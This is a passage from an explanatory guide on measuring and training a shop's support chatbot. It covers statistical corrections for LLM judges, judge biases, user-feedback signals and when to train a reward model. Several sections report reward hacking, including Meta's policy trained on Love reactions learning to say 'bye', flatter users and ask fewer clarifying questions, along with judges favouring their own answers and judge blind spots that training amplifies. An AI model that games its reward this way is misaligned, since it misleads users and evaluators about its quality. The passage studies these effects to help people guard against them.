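Estimating the 70% to within ten points either way would take about 80 failures. If a quarter of replies fail, the expert has to read about 320 to find that many, and if only 5% fail, about 1,600. She can't save time by reading only the replies the judge marked as failures, because she would never see the ones it missed, and the judge would seem to catch every failure.

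The shop included extra failures among its examples, so failures will be less common in live conversations. Suppose the judge keeps the same sensitivity and specificity but only 5% of live replies deserve to fail. Agreement rises to 95% because there are more easy passes, kappa falls to 0.58, and the expert would pass nearly half of the replies the judge fails. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends comparing judges by the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 83% here and does not depend on how common failures are. The shop should still report the two rates separately, because passing a bad reply and failing a good one have very different consequences.

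*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored a live transaction assistant and caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. With a judge like that and no labels to check it against, a reported failure rate near zero is compatible with almost any true rate.

### Correcting a measured pass rate

If the shop knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, it can correct for them. The replies that the judge passes consist of good ones it recognises and bad ones it misses:

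observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge then scores 1,000 live replies and passes 80% of them, the corrected pass rate is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.967 + 0.70 − 1), or 75%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

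The 75% is less exact than it looks, because it treats the 70% specificity as known. If the specificity were 40%, the same observed 80% would be corrected to 55%, and if it were 89%, to 81%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that includes the uncertainty in the observed rate and both error rates. For the shop, it runs from about 60% to 90%, and it stays almost that wide however many replies the judge scores. The expert's verdicts on 40 randomly chosen replies, without the judge, would give 60% to 86%. In one of the paper's examples, with a judge of similar specificity, it took about 200 labels to narrow the interval to ten points.

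*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the same correction with more labels. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. On 164 pairs with known answers, it correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study used these rates to correct GPT-5.4's verdicts on 65,704 pairs, and redrew both rates 10,000 times so that the final interval reflected their uncertainty. With very few labels, the correction can produce impossible rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one correction relied on only three examples of the rarer class, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

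Correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the replies it is scoring as on the labelled ones. Lee and colleagues point out that if this holds, the mix of good and bad replies can differ between the two sets, so the shop can use its failure-heavy set. But the rates may change when a different model writes the replies. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges mark biology answers from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. For one judge, sensitivity plus specificity minus one (the number the formula divides by) was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, barely better than guessing. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. A shop comparing a new assistant with the old one therefore needs labels on replies from both.

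### Combining judge scores with expert labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, gets more out of a few human labels. It doesn't estimate the two error rates separately. Instead, it measures how much the judge's average differs from the expert's on replies that both have marked, and subtracts this difference from the judge's average on everything else:

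estimate = judge's average on many replies − average of (judge − expert) on the labelled replies

Suppose the expert marks 40 live replies, drawn at random, and the results match the table above. The judge passes 32 and she passes 30, so the judge is too generous by five percentage points. Subtracting five from the 80% it passed among 1,000 other replies gives 75% again, but the interval is now roughly 65% to 85%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples this method has a smaller variance than the error-rate correction, and reports the same result in simulations. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight estimated from the data. If the judge's scores are uninformative, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate relies on the expert's labels alone.

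Arawjo gives a formula for how much the judge adds. With m expert labels, N replies in total and a correlation of ρ between the judge's verdicts and the expert's, the labels are worth:

m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

For the shop, ρ² is 0.52, so 40 labels and 1,000 judge scores are worth about 80 labels. Even unlimited judge scores would raise that only to about 83. Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile when ρ² is at least 0.4, and too poor to use when it is below 0.2.

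Savings may be smaller for developers of the strongest models. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, 2024) shows that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, these methods cannot save more than half of the human labels, and they save even less in practice. Judges can also be weak on matters of taste. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with only 68% of human preferences between chatbot answers. If the two outcomes were about equally common, ρ² would be about 0.13, which is below Arawjo's minimum. In response, the paper trains a classifier to predict which comparisons GPT-5.2 would judge as people did, in order to leave out the others.

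The method needs a random sample of labels. Lee and colleagues show that it can be biased when the labelled replies differ from those the judge scores. If the shop used its original 40 replies, which contain a high share of failures, it would subtract the wrong amount. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions of the method also assume that earlier results do not influence which examples people label next, and develops a version for rankings without that assumption. For the shop, drawing new replies at random is simpler. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each version of a product being compared, and the accompanying software reports no results for fewer than 15.

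The correction still matters when agreement is high. In Arawjo's simulations of comparisons between two equally good systems, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 could still find a difference about 37% of the time if it was strongly biased towards one of them. A sound test would find one 5% of the time. Kappa is an average over all the replies, so a bias towards one system may hardly affect it.

### Testing on examples the developers have seen

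These calculations all assume that the 40 replies did not influence the prompt. If ten versions of the prompt would each agree with the expert on 85% of replies in the long run, and their mistakes were unrelated, the best of the ten would score about 93% on the 40 replies by luck alone. Versions of one prompt tend to make the same mistakes, so the real inflation is usually smaller, but it always favours the version the developers choose. Arawjo tried eight prompts for sorting support tickets and repeatedly drew 20 of 120 tickets as a test set. In 43% of draws, the prompt that scored highest on the 20 was not the best on all 120.

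Arawjo compares adjusting a prompt after reading the judge's errors to p-hacking, in which researchers repeat an analysis until something looks significant. Once developers have used the 40 replies to adjust the prompt, those replies have become building examples, and the next test needs new ones. Chrome for Developers recommends a final test on 15 to 20 fresh examples, which can expose a badly overfitted prompt but little else. If five of the 20 were failures and the judge caught them all, the interval for its specificity would still run from 57% to 100%.

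Cross-validation, which the Genie Code researchers used, gets more out of scarce labels. If the shop split its examples into five groups of 12 and scored each group with a judge built from the other four, it would get 60 test verdicts instead of 40. The method works well when software builds the judge, because each round can start from nothing, whereas a developer who edits the judge by hand remembers the examples from the last round.

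The way the examples are divided can also affect the measured accuracy. When van den Burg and colleagues repeated their tests with ten random divisions, the accuracy of one adjusted judge averaged about 44%, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points. A single division could have made that judge look much better or worse. Repeating the division reveals this variation, but it doesn't make up for the small sample because it reuses the same 60 replies.

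### When the experts disagree

The head of support makes mistakes too. Suppose one in 20 of her marks is a slip that she would correct on another day. A judge that applied her standard perfectly would then agree with 95% of her marks, and about two of the shop judge's four apparent errors may be her slips.

To find out, she can mark the same replies again without seeing her earlier verdicts. She should redo all 40, because the random 10% that Chrome for Developers suggests rechecking after a week would be only four replies. Rechecking only the four disagreements would be quicker, but it would bias the result, because every changed verdict would raise the agreement and she would miss any replies that she and the judge had both got wrong.

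Chrome for Developers warns that a judge "cannot be more aligned than the humans who built it", but this limit is less simple when there are several experts. On the six tasks where van den Burg and colleagues had more than one human grader, the graders agreed with one another only 21% to 45% of the time. On four of the six, the best judges, after adjustment, matched individual graders more often than the graders matched each other. As with the fluency ratings described earlier, a judge could achieve this by giving nearly everything the most common grade, so the result is weak evidence that the judges understand the task better than the graders do.

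In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), seven people compared 23 pairs of answers, and any two of them chose the same winner 62% of the time. They agreed 92% of the time when asked about particular qualities, such as which answer was more specific. The researchers had picked most of the pairs because language models disagreed about them, so 62% is probably lower than usual. But the gap suggests that two of the shop's experts could agree that a reply is accurate and cold, and still disagree about whether to pass it. They would need to decide how much coldness matters, which a longer definition of "cold" would not settle.

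### Biases and how to check for them

An average agreement rate can hide a judge's bias towards something that has little to do with quality. The most familiar biases are towards answers in a particular position, longer answers, and the judge's own answers.

To check for position bias, Cao and colleagues showed pairs of answers in both orders to 21 models, ranging from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, and found a severe bias in two of them. This compares well with the 2023 judges described earlier, but the shop won't know whether its own judge is one of the exceptions until it tests it. Counting a verdict that changes with the order as a tie removes the bias, but *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) warns that such procedures can turn moderate but real differences into ties and hide improvements. The shop should therefore record how many ties came from swapping the order.

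A judge can be right to prefer long answers. In Cao and colleagues' data, the preferred answer tended to be longer in one collection of comparisons and shorter in another. The shop needs to know whether its judge values length more than the expert does.

Arawjo uses invented scores to show how badly this bias can mislead. A student tells a feedback tool to write more plainly, which makes its answers shorter and better. The judge rewards length, so it scores the new version 0.08 points lower on a 25-point scale, and the student nearly abandons it. A standard measure of agreement between the judge and human marks is 0.83 on fifteen sessions, each with an answer from both versions, so the judge seems reliable. But prediction-powered inference with the same labels puts the new version 1.43 points ahead, close to the true gain of 1.5.

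With enough labels, the shop could plot the judge's errors against reply length. *Metric Match* (2026) mentions a related method: AlpacaEval, a test of chat models, uses regression to adjust for length. Four errors are too few for either method. The shop can instead add filler sentences to replies the judge has already marked and see whether any verdict changes, which needs no new expert labels.

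Self-preference arises when the judge and the assistant are the same model or closely related ones. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and each ranked all eight answers. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. Detailed criteria may not prevent this. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found the bias in judges working from rubrics, and differences in length did not explain it.

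A model may also favour its own answers because they are better, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) stresses. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a check to separate the two explanations. On questions the judge answered wrongly, the check compares how often the judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer from an equally capable model, and counts only the excess as self-preference. The shop could do something similar with replies the expert has failed, taken from its own assistant and from one built on another company's model.

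### Measuring an average and training a policy

A judge can be useful for measurement even if it gets some replies wrong, because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 8 mistakes in one direction and 16 in the other, which moved the measured rate by only four percentage points. The shop can also correct an average afterwards. A similar correction would not help in training, because subtracting five points from every reward would leave the bad replies that the judge passes with the same advantage over other replies.

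This also changes which errors matter. A judge that scored every reply half a point too high would distort an uncorrected average but do little harm in training that compares several replies to the same message, because all of them would gain equally. A narrow blind spot can do more harm in training. Suppose the three bad replies that the judge passed were all cold ones that opened with "We apologise for any inconvenience." In ordinary use they are 3 replies in 40, and the corrections above allow for them. During training, each one earns full marks, so such replies become more common. The judge's 70% specificity then no longer applies, because it was measured on a mix of failures in which these were only a part. Correcting each verdict separately, as Kola and colleagues do, could help, but that correction would also be based on replies written before training began.

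Before using the judge for training, the shop should therefore test it on replies that are likely to fool it. Developers can give the assistant the judge's criteria, ask for replies that meet them while giving as little real help as possible, and send the ones the judge passes to the head of support for grading. In the held-out set, she failed 3 of the 32 replies the judge passed. If she fails a much larger share of the new replies, the judge may still be good enough to track the shop's average, but it isn't ready to train the assistant.

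## What does feedback from users measure?

After a year in service, the shop's assistant has received thousands of feedback events, far more than the verdicts its head of support has had time to give. A customer clicks thumbs-down, types "that's not what I asked", or comes back the next morning with the same question. Each event records what a customer did after reading a reply. The quality of the reply is only one possible reason for that action, and a reward model trained on these events will learn the other reasons too.

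### Explicit and implicit signals

People give explicit signals to express an opinion, usually through thumbs, emoji reactions or written complaints. Implicit signals are things people do for their own purposes, such as continuing a conversation or returning the next day, and developers have to infer from them what the person thought of the reply. For the shop, the main kinds look roughly like this:

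| Event | Who produces it | How often | How late | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Customers with strong feelings | Rarely | Seconds to minutes | The refund decision, the courier, a slip of the finger |
| Emoji reaction | Customers who chat as they would with a friend | Rarely | Often at the end of the chat | Politeness, saying goodbye |
| Written complaint | Customers with a serious problem and time to write | Very rarely | Hours to weeks | An earlier reply, the product itself |
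| Continuing the chat | Any customer | In many chats | Minutes | Interest, or an answer that didn't help |
| Asking for a new answer | Customers who know they can | Occasionally | Seconds | Curiosity, a change of mind |
| Keeping or editing a draft | The shop's own staff | On every draft they handle | Minutes | A busy shift, personal style |
| Returning the next day | Any customer | Known for every customer | A day or more | A new order, or the old problem |

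Explicit signals are the easiest to interpret, but few people give them. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analysed nine weeks of logs from 372 engineers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The engineers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. At that rate, a shop that sends 1,000 replies a day would collect about 2,200 ratings in a year.

Implicit signals are far more common, but the same action can mean opposite things. In the Google logs, conversations in which engineers expressed frustration lasted about 10 turns, compared with 6 for positive conversations and 4 for neutral ones. An entertainment chatbot company might count a long conversation as a success, but in the shop, a second message more often means that the first reply left something out.

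Staff edits are probably the shop's best implicit signal. Support agents know the refund policy and handle every draft on their shift, not just the ones that provoke strong feelings. Each edit also produces two versions of a reply to the same message. But an agent with 30 customers waiting may send a mediocre draft unchanged, and a fussy agent may rewrite a good one. A customer's return visit the next day is much harder to use because it follows a whole conversation, and the shop can't tell which reply prompted it.

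In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid crowd workers reading chatbot answers and tracked their gaze by webcam. Adding this data raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%, which suggests that people reveal preferences they never state. A shop would have trouble collecting the gaze data, though, because few shoppers would turn on a webcam to ask about a parcel.

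### Silence is not a negative label

Most replies get no explicit feedback at all. It is tempting to label a thumbs-up as 1 and everything else as 0, and a model trained that way can predict thumbs-ups quite well. But leaving aside accidental clicks, a thumbs-up depends on two things:

chance of a thumbs-up = chance that the customer is satisfied × chance that a satisfied customer clicks

Suppose a plain answer about opening hours satisfies 95% of customers, and 0.2% of those satisfied click thumbs-up. The thumbs-up rate is then 0.19%. A reply about a missing birthday present satisfies only 60%, but 5% of those customers are relieved enough to click, so its rate is 3%. The model would score the second kind of reply about 16 times as high as the first, although the second fails far more often.

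When a customer doesn't complain, the reason is just as unclear. They may be happy, may have given up and phoned instead, or may not yet know that the refund date in the reply was wrong.

The rule for interpreting silence and neutral messages will decide most of the labels. About three-quarters of the engineers' turns in the Google logs were neutral. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), a language model rereads past conversations and classifies each user's next message as feedback on what came before. Its prompt treats moving on to the next stage as positive, but instructs the model to lean towards negative if a message sounds neutral. If the shop also leaned towards negative for neutral messages, a customer who got a good answer about a parcel and then asked "Do you sell helmets?" could count against the assistant.

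### Who responds

The people who respond are not a random sample. Suppose the assistant satisfies the customer with 9,000 of 10,000 replies, and that one in 200 satisfied customers clicks thumbs-up while one in 20 dissatisfied customers clicks thumbs-down. The shop receives 45 thumbs-ups and 50 thumbs-downs, so only 47% of the ratings are positive even though 90% of the replies satisfied the customer. More clicks at the same rates would narrow the confidence interval but leave the estimate near 47%.

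The shop can't correct for this using the clicks alone. It would also get 45 thumbs-ups and 50 thumbs-downs if only half of the replies satisfied customers, and 0.9% of satisfied customers and 1% of dissatisfied ones clicked. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random" because whether a label exists depends on what the label would have been.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated the problem with a public set of chatbot answers graded by GPT-4. They invented users who were more likely to respond on some topics and when dissatisfied, and varied the strength of the bias. The plain average of the feedback differed from the true figure by 25 to 43 percentage points. They also cite a live product whose quality appeared to be 34% from the feedback and 83% after correction, but both numbers come from their own earlier publication,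 and the 83% is an estimate.

Morandi and Viswanathan's correction starts by grouping conversations by topic. If refunds make up 10% of the shop's conversations but 60% of its ratings, the shop can calculate approval separately for each topic and weight refunds at 10%. This removes the distortion between topics, but it still assumes that within a topic, happy and unhappy customers are equally likely to click. Morandi and Viswanathan relax that assumption by giving their model rough prior estimates of the response rates, which reduced the error from 22–33 points to 4–13. They say that an operator can get the necessary figures from its feedback channel, but the shop's channel shows only 45 clicks and 50 clicks, which fit both 90% and 50% satisfaction. The shop would learn more from the head of support's verdicts on a random sample of replies than from further modelling.

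The bias can run in either direction. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, includes 42,857 rated conversations from October 2024, and 75.7% of the ratings were thumbs-up. In the Google logs, negative messages outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. *Who's in Charge?* warns that people who rate Claude are a self-selected group, and uses their ratings to follow trends over time, without comparing the rates directly with those in general traffic. The shop could also use its ratings to follow trends, provided it leaves the thumbs buttons where they are, because moving them might change which customers click.

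### Meta's Love reactions

The most detailed public account of training on such signals is *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which describes work on Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot. Users can hold a finger on a reply and choose a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. About 0.1% of replies get one.

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful enough, clearly positive or negative, and associated with long-term satisfaction. They measured long-term satisfaction by retention, meaning whether a new user was still active between 8 and 14 days after first using the chatbot. They compared several signals from each user's first day, controlling for factors such as how many messages the user had sent. A rise of ten percentage points in a user's rate of Love reactions went with 8% higher odds of returning. The same rise went with 5% higher odds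 for thumbs-ups and 7% lower odds for thumbs-downs. These associations are modest, since 8% higher odds would raise a 30% chance of returning to only about 31.6%.

Love reactions were chosen because they had the strongest association with retention, but that association does not show that they measure benefit to users. Warm, sociable people may both send more Love reactions and enjoy chatbots more, whatever the replies are like. Retention is itself a doubtful measure of benefit. A lonely person may return every day to a chatbot that does them little good, and a customer may return to a shop's chatbot because their parcel still hasn't come.

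Han and colleagues then trained a model, called P[Love], to predict whether a reply would receive a Love reaction. They started from a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and used a million examples, each with a reply, up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, and a label of 1 or 0. A random million would have contained only about 1,000 Love reactions, so they raised the share of positive examples to 10%. This gives the model far more positive examples to learn from, but it also inflates the scores. Without a correction, a score of 50% works out to about a 0.9% chance of a Love reaction in live use.

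On 5,000 conversations from after the training period, P[Love] ranked a reply with a heart above one without a heart about 85% of the time. Those replies came from different conversations, so some of that accuracy could come from recognising friendly chats. Han and colleagues separately tested whether labels on unrelated replies can teach a model to compare two replies to the same message. They trained a model on one reply from each pair in a public preference dataset, and accuracy was only 3% lower than with the full pairs. This is encouraging, but annotators had judged every reply in that dataset, so the test didn't account for users who give no feedback or who choose which replies to rate.

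**Prediction.** P[Love] predicted Meta's own statistics very well. Han and colleagues used it to score replies from ten earlier versions of the chatbot to the same 10,000 prompts. They then compared the average scores with the changes in Love reactions that Meta had measured in A/B tests, experiments in which users are randomly assigned to different versions. The correlation was 0.95, and although there were only ten versions, a rough 95% interval still runs from 0.80 to 0.99. But Meta had not trained any of these versions to earn Love reactions, so the forecasts may not stay accurate once a policy is trained on P[Love].

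Han and colleagues next trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter policy by repeatedly sampling four replies to a prompt and training on the one that scored best. All three versions used a helpfulness reward with a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward with a weight of 0.3, both learned from annotators. They differed only in the weight on P[Love].

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
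| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in live Love reactions | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies on safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals on tests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Meta tested the three versions on at least a million prompts each. Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million replies to 1,097 for the moderate version and 1,280 for the aggressive one. The published intervals for these gains are 0.7% to 19% and 19% to 37%. They treat every prompt as independent, although one person may send dozens, so the real uncertainty is probably larger and the moderate version's gain is less certain than its interval suggests. The P[Love] scores ranked the versions correctly but rose by 18% and 33%, more than the hearts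 did.

Han and colleagues describe the drops in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. Those percentages mean little, because only the gaps between a reward model's scores are informative. The scores of the baseline and the aggressive version differ by 0.25. For the kind of reward model they used, a gap of that size between two replies implies that annotators would prefer the higher-scoring one about 56% of the time. The share of unsafe replies rose by more than a percentage point in both trained versions. In their introduction, Han and colleagues write that the training raised Love reactions by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with their results for the aggressive version.

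The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The policy also learned to say goodbye, because messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive a heart in the training data. People often send a heart to close a conversation. One reply to a simple greeting thanked the user for the chat and wished them a wonderful day, and the aggressive version repeatedly said "bye" to a user who was typing gibberish. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

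P[Love] also gave low scores to some justified refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to compensate. P[Love] was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and they concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. They recommend using it alongside separate checks when deciding whether to release a new version.

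The live test also counted Love reactions, which the policy had been trained to elicit. Han and colleagues chose these reactions because they are associated with retention, but did not report retention for the three versions. More Love reactions could mean that people were happier with the chatbot, or that it had become better at prompting them to react.

### Four biases in user signals

A different team at Meta reached a more cautious conclusion. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the development of language models that play characters, many of them created by users, on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team experimented with five signals: continuing the chat within ten minutes, a Love reaction, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. In a small study, the models that predicted continuing and thumbs-ups largely agreed with a reward model trained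 on annotators' preferences. But the team found four biases that made user signals unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning.

The first is delayed feedback. Users tend to give a thumbs-up to a concrete answer rather than to the clarifying question that led to it. When a customer with three open orders asks "Where's my parcel?", the best reply is "Which order do you mean?", but hardly anyone will give it a thumbs-up. A model trained on thumbs-ups will score a long reply that guesses the order above the clarifying question.

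A related problem is that people often click thumbs-up as they leave a conversation, when the last reply is likely to contain a thank-you or a good-night, so the model learns to reward flattery. Han and colleagues found a very similar problem with "bye" in a different product with a different button.

Rates of positive and negative feedback also differ by task, so a model can score well by recognising the task without assessing the reply. Nie and colleagues give romantic role-play and image generation as examples of such tasks. At the shop, the model could learn to rate answers about helmets as good and answers about refunds as bad.

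Finally, the models gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier turns. If a customer wrote "brilliant, thank you" two messages earlier, the model may score the next reply highly whatever it contains.

A bonus for the task or for the customer's earlier mood does little harm when the shop compares drafts for the same message, because every draft gets the same bonus. It can still distort the shop's choice of which conversations to train on. The biases towards guesses and farewells depend on the reply's wording, so they would remain in every comparison between drafts, and training would amplify them.

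Nie and colleagues kept annotators' preferences as the main reward, partly because of the biases and partly because one release had failed after over-optimisation. They used the models that predict whether users will continue or give a thumbs-up only as extra scores for choosing which sampled replies to add to the training data. This selection still favours replies that score well on those signals, but it can only pick from replies a model has already written, whereas reinforcement learning keeps generating new replies that score higher.

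| | Meta AI chatbot | Meta's AI characters |
|---|---|---|
| Signals used | Love reactions | Continuing within ten minutes, thumbs-ups |
| Role in training | Part of the reward | Extra scores for selecting training data |
| Annotators' judgements | Helpfulness and safety rewards | Main reward |
| Live result | Love reactions rose by 9.7% and 28% | Engagement rose in 7 of 8 releases |
| What the result leaves open | Whether users benefited or stayed | How much the user signals contributed |

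The results are compatible. The chatbot experiment shows that a user signal in the reward can greatly change live behaviour, and the "bye" replies are an example of what Nie and colleagues wanted to avoid. Their approach may well be safer, but the evidence for it is less direct, because each release changed many things at once and they did not isolate the effect of the user signals.

The two signals also reward opposite behaviours. A policy trained on Love reactions learned to end conversations, while a reward for continuing would favour whatever keeps people talking. Neither signal measures what the shop wants, which is for customers to get their problem solved and then leave.

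### Feedback in users' own words

Customers also give feedback inside the conversation, for example by writing "no, the other order". Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the sentiment of each message that followed an answer from Google's coding assistant. The model labeled about 8% of all turns positive or negative, more than 13 times as many as had a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Its labels matched human readers' labels in 75% of the cases they checked. At first it often labeled pasted error messages as anger, so the researchers had to separate the engineers' own words from computer output. Engineers with more positive messages were slightly more likely to keep using the assistant (correlation 0.15).

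In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two public collections of conversations. LMSYS-chat-1M comes from a website where people compare chatbots, and WildChat comes from people who shared their logs in return for free access to GPT models. They labelled 109 conversations by hand and found that most of the feedback was negative. Between half and nine-tenths of users' second messages contained feedback on the first answer, and by the fifth message nearly all did.

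Praise was an unreliable guide to quality. In the LMSYS data, prompts that led to praise were of lower quality than randomly chosen ones, and in both collections they were slightly more toxic. Liu and colleagues read the conversations and found users praising chatbots for complying with requests that the chatbots should have refused. A reward model trained on that praise would learn to reward the same compliance.

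Training on the feedback gave mixed results. Liu and colleagues first trained two small models towards replies that users had praised and away from ones they had criticised. On WildBench, a test of difficult real requests, one model's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with the LMSYS feedback and to 24.3 with the WildChat feedback. They then had a stronger model rewrite the criticised replies, either using the user's objection or starting from scratch, and trained on the rewrites. With WildChat data, using the objection raised the same model's score on short questions from 6.38 to 6.86 but lowered its WildBench score from 28.0 to 23.4. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess what users left unsaid may make a model less faithful to a detailed request.

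Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the evaluation was at fault. They have some stake in the dispute because they devised the categories of feedback that Liu and colleagues used. They planted errors in good answers, for instance by deleting a condition from a database command so that it would erase every user. They then asked models to improve the answers, with or without a comment explaining how to fix the error. A large model fixed 95.6% of the errors with the comment and 86.3% without it. A small model fixed 77.9% with the comment and 42.7% without it. Even telling the models only that something was wrong helped a little.

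In the cases where the large model had fixed the planted error only with the comment's help, a language model acting as judge often missed the improvement, preferring the corrected answer just 54.6% of the time. It seemed to favor improvements in style. The judge also did worse on errors that another model had been unable to fix without help, which suggests that models share weaknesses that a user's comment can make up for.

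This is good evidence that accurate feedback contains information a model lacks, and weaker evidence that real users' feedback is accurate. In the planted cases, the comment was right by design. On real conversations, the large model addressed the user's objection 89% of the time with the feedback and 70% without it, but those figures come from an automatic check that agreed poorly with a human reader (kappa 0.24). The check also measured only whether the reply did what the user wanted, which is not always an improvement. The experiments revised individual answers and didn't train a model, so they don't show what happens when a model learns from thousands of comments.

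Even a justified objection may apply to only one person. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They had a model sort real feedback, and it judged that only 47.9% applied to everyone who might ask the same question. At the shop, "I ordered the blue one" is useful in that conversation but not as a general standard for replies.

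### Whose judgement should count?

The best argument for using these signals is that they come from the people the product serves. Han and colleagues argue that annotators trained on researchers' guidelines may not share users' priorities. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 95 papers and found it unclear how to collect feedback without bias, especially on subjective preferences and values. The shop's head of support can judge the tone of a reply, but only the customer knows whether it felt kind and whether they understood what to do next.

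Customers can't see every error. Nam and colleagues note that a user may be satisfied with a plausible answer that is subtly wrong, or frustrated by a correct one they don't understand. Suppose the assistant promises a refund in two days when the shop's policy says ten. The customer clicks thumbs-up and leaves, though they might have clicked thumbs-down if the assistant had correctly said ten days. If they complain a week later, the complaint will probably be in a new conversation, and the false promise will stay in the training data labeled as a success.

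The shop can check dates and order numbers against its records, ask the head of support about policy, and give customers' reactions more weight on clarity and tone. It can also use feedback to decide which conversations she reads, as Nam and colleagues suggest doing with strongly positive or negative messages. The most useful cases may be replies that customers liked but she would fail. She will have to read each conversation to find out whether the customer missed an error or her own standard leaves out something that customers care about.

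## When is it worth training a reward model?

Whether a team should replace its prompted judge with a trained reward model depends on how many replies it scores and how often its rules change, so no fixed number of labels can settle the question. A shop with 5,000 reliable preference pairs may be better off keeping its judge if it scores a few hundred replies a day and changes its refund rules every month. Training may be the right choice for a shop with only 1,000 pairs if it is about to score millions of replies by rules that have stayed the same for a year.

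### What the decision depends on

| | Favours the prompted judge | Favours a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the product's own held-out cases | Both match the expert about equally well | The reward model is clearly better |
| Cost and delay per score | Scores are cheap enough and can wait | A customer or a training run is waiting |
| Number of scores | Thousands | Millions |
| Criteria | Still changing | Settled |
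| Privacy | A vendor may see the data | Messages have to stay in-house |
| Control | The team can retest when a vendor changes its model | The team needs the same evaluator for months |

The shop can measure accuracy only on its own cases, and it needs far more of them than the 40 it used to test the judge. Suppose the head of support picks the better draft in each of 400 new pairs, and the judge and the reward model do the same. The two evaluators disagree on 60 pairs, and the reward model is right on 36 of those and the judge on 24. That puts the reward model three percentage points ahead, but two equally accurate evaluators would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time. The shop would need roughly 1,300 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point lead. If it can't collect that many, it should treat the two as equally accurate and choose between them on other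 grounds.

Changing criteria are a strong reason to wait. Developers can edit a prompt in an afternoon, but to update a reward model they have to find the preference pairs whose labels are now wrong, relabel them and train again.

Privacy and control are good reasons for the shop to run a model on its own machines, but it could do that by prompting an open model, without training one. Customers' messages contain names and addresses, and a vendor can change or withdraw the model behind its service. However, models small enough to run cheaply are often poor judges. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, prompted 13 models with at most 8 billion parameters to rank four responses. On average, the models put the best one first 21% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They were given no rubric, so a shop with a good one should get better results.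 Still, a company that has to keep its data in-house and can't afford a large model has a better case for training than one with either problem alone.

### The cost of five million scores

Suppose the shop trains its assistant for 10,000 steps, and at each step the assistant writes four replies to each of 128 customer messages. Every reply needs a score:

10,000 × 128 × 4 = 5,120,000 scores

The prices in this example are assumptions, and a team should substitute its own. Vendors charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. Suppose the judge reads 2,000 tokens of instructions, examples and conversation at $1 per million, and writes a 200-token critique at $5 per million. Each score then costs 0.3 cents, and the whole run costs $15,360. If a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 20 replies a second on a processor rented at $3 an hour, it would finish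 the same run in 71 hours for about $213.

The reward model also has costs that don't depend on the number of scores. The table leaves out the cost of having the head of support mark a sample of replies, because both the prompted judge and the reward model require it.
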